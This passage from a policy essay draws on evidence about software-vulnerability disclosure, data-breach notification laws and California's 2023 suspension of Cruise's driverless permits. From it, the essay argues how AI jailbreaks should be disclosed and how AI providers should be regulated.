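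The 0.74 figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages eight changes from one period to the next, and the three that ended in January 2003 account for all of the increase. In the largest of these, attacks on published flaws rose by only 0.31 a day, while attacks on the secret flaws used for comparison happened to fall by 2.27. Over the last four changes, publication made almost no difference. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and the honeypots counted attempts, which are a poor measure of damage.

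A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure. Attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure, and the risk of an early first attack was higher. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks didn't change, but the attacks came earlier and over a shorter period. Earlier attacks are still worse for users who haven't yet protected themselves.

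AI providers have an advantage over software vendors because improved filters on a hosted model reach every customer at once and give attackers no patch to study. But a partly fixed jailbreak is still much like a published software flaw with no patch. The software evidence therefore supports the earlier proposal to tell the public that a serious jailbreak exists but withhold the method, at least until the affected providers have blocked the known attack.

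### Data-breach notices and identity theft

Breach-notification laws require companies to warn people whose personal data may have been stolen. Those people can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports so that a thief can't open accounts in their names. Lawmakers also hope that companies will improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending notices. California passed the first such law, and 45 US states had one by the end of 2009.

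*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. It compared US states using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so those without a law served as a comparison for those with one. The regression in an earlier version of the paper used 800 observations, one for each state in each half-year, and accounted for lasting differences between states, nationwide trends, income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

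That estimate changed across drafts. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes an early version that found no statistically significant effect. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* says the early version, which used data up to 2007, found a 2% reduction. A later draft put it at 5.7%.

It is also unclear whether the 6.1% reduction applies to all identity theft or only to theft caused by breaches. The complaints cover every kind of identity theft, including theft that starts with a lost wallet, and breaches caused at most 35% of the known cases. If the 6.1% applies to all identity theft, the laws must have reduced theft caused by breaches by at least 17%. If it applies only to theft caused by breaches, total identity theft fell by about 2% or less.

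Later researchers remain unsure how well data breach notification laws work, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls their effectiveness "far from settled". Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, objects that scholars have treated the laws as interchangeable, although they differ in who receives the notice, who can enforce the law and how likely harm must be before notice is required. At least 25 states required notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably obtained the data, while others required it only if harm seemed likely. Lawmakers face the same choice in deciding whether to require disclosure of AI jailbreaks that nobody has yet used.

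Reported breaches increased after the laws passed, partly because companies that had kept quiet now had to report them, so Romanosky and colleagues measured identity theft instead. If an AI regulator judged a new disclosure duty by the number of reported jailbreaks, the duty would seem to have made models less safe.

A warning helps its recipients only if they can act on it. A bank that learns its AI assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection can disconnect the assistant from its payment system. Nobody can send a similar warning to the future victims of a jailbreak, because nobody knows who they will be. Disclosure could still help by putting pressure on companies, but that pressure may be weak. Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which a company's share price fell by 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, and the effect was short-lived.

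### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its driverless permits. According to the DMV's suspension order, the company showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown officials the whole video at the meeting.

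On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, with immediate effect and no end date. Its reasons included that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also told Cruise the steps required to apply for reinstatement.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024, the firm reported that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not pointed it out themselves. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

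In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay fines of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, and $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency for crash reports that left out the dragging. That November, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing its driverless permits in California was far more serious, and Cruise still hadn't recovered them when General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

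The case supports the earlier argument that small fines can't make concealment unprofitable but the threat of suspension might. However, the dragging was itself a serious safety failure, and the DMV might have suspended Cruise's permits even if the company had described it fully on the first day. One case also can't show whether other companies became more candid afterwards.

California could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate and the rules allowed the state to suspend it for misrepresentation. The European Commission can fine an AI provider for misleading answers, but Article 93 doesn't list them as a ground for restricting a model. An AI law could add that ground without requiring a licence for every release. It should also require providers to state the worst known facts in plain words, because a provider that sends a regulator thousands of pages of test logs with a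 universal jailbreak somewhere among them discloses little more than Cruise did with its video.

Driverless cars are easier to restrict by degrees than AI models. In August 2023, after earlier collisions, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, with no more than 50 driverless cars on the road by day and 150 by night. Halving the fleet roughly halves the exposure to accidents. Halving the number of people who can use an AI model may achieve much less, because a single attacker with a universal jailbreak can do a great deal of damage. A provider can switch off a hosted model even faster than Cruise could recall its taxis. However, attackers can then move to another model, whereas passengers who switched from Cruise to another taxi posed no danger.

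The crash was also hard to hide because there was a victim and video evidence, and another agency knew what had happened. A jailbreak that a company's own testers find may leave no evidence outside the company, so the threat of suspension would deter companies from hiding it only if auditors or whistleblowers had a good chance of exposing it.
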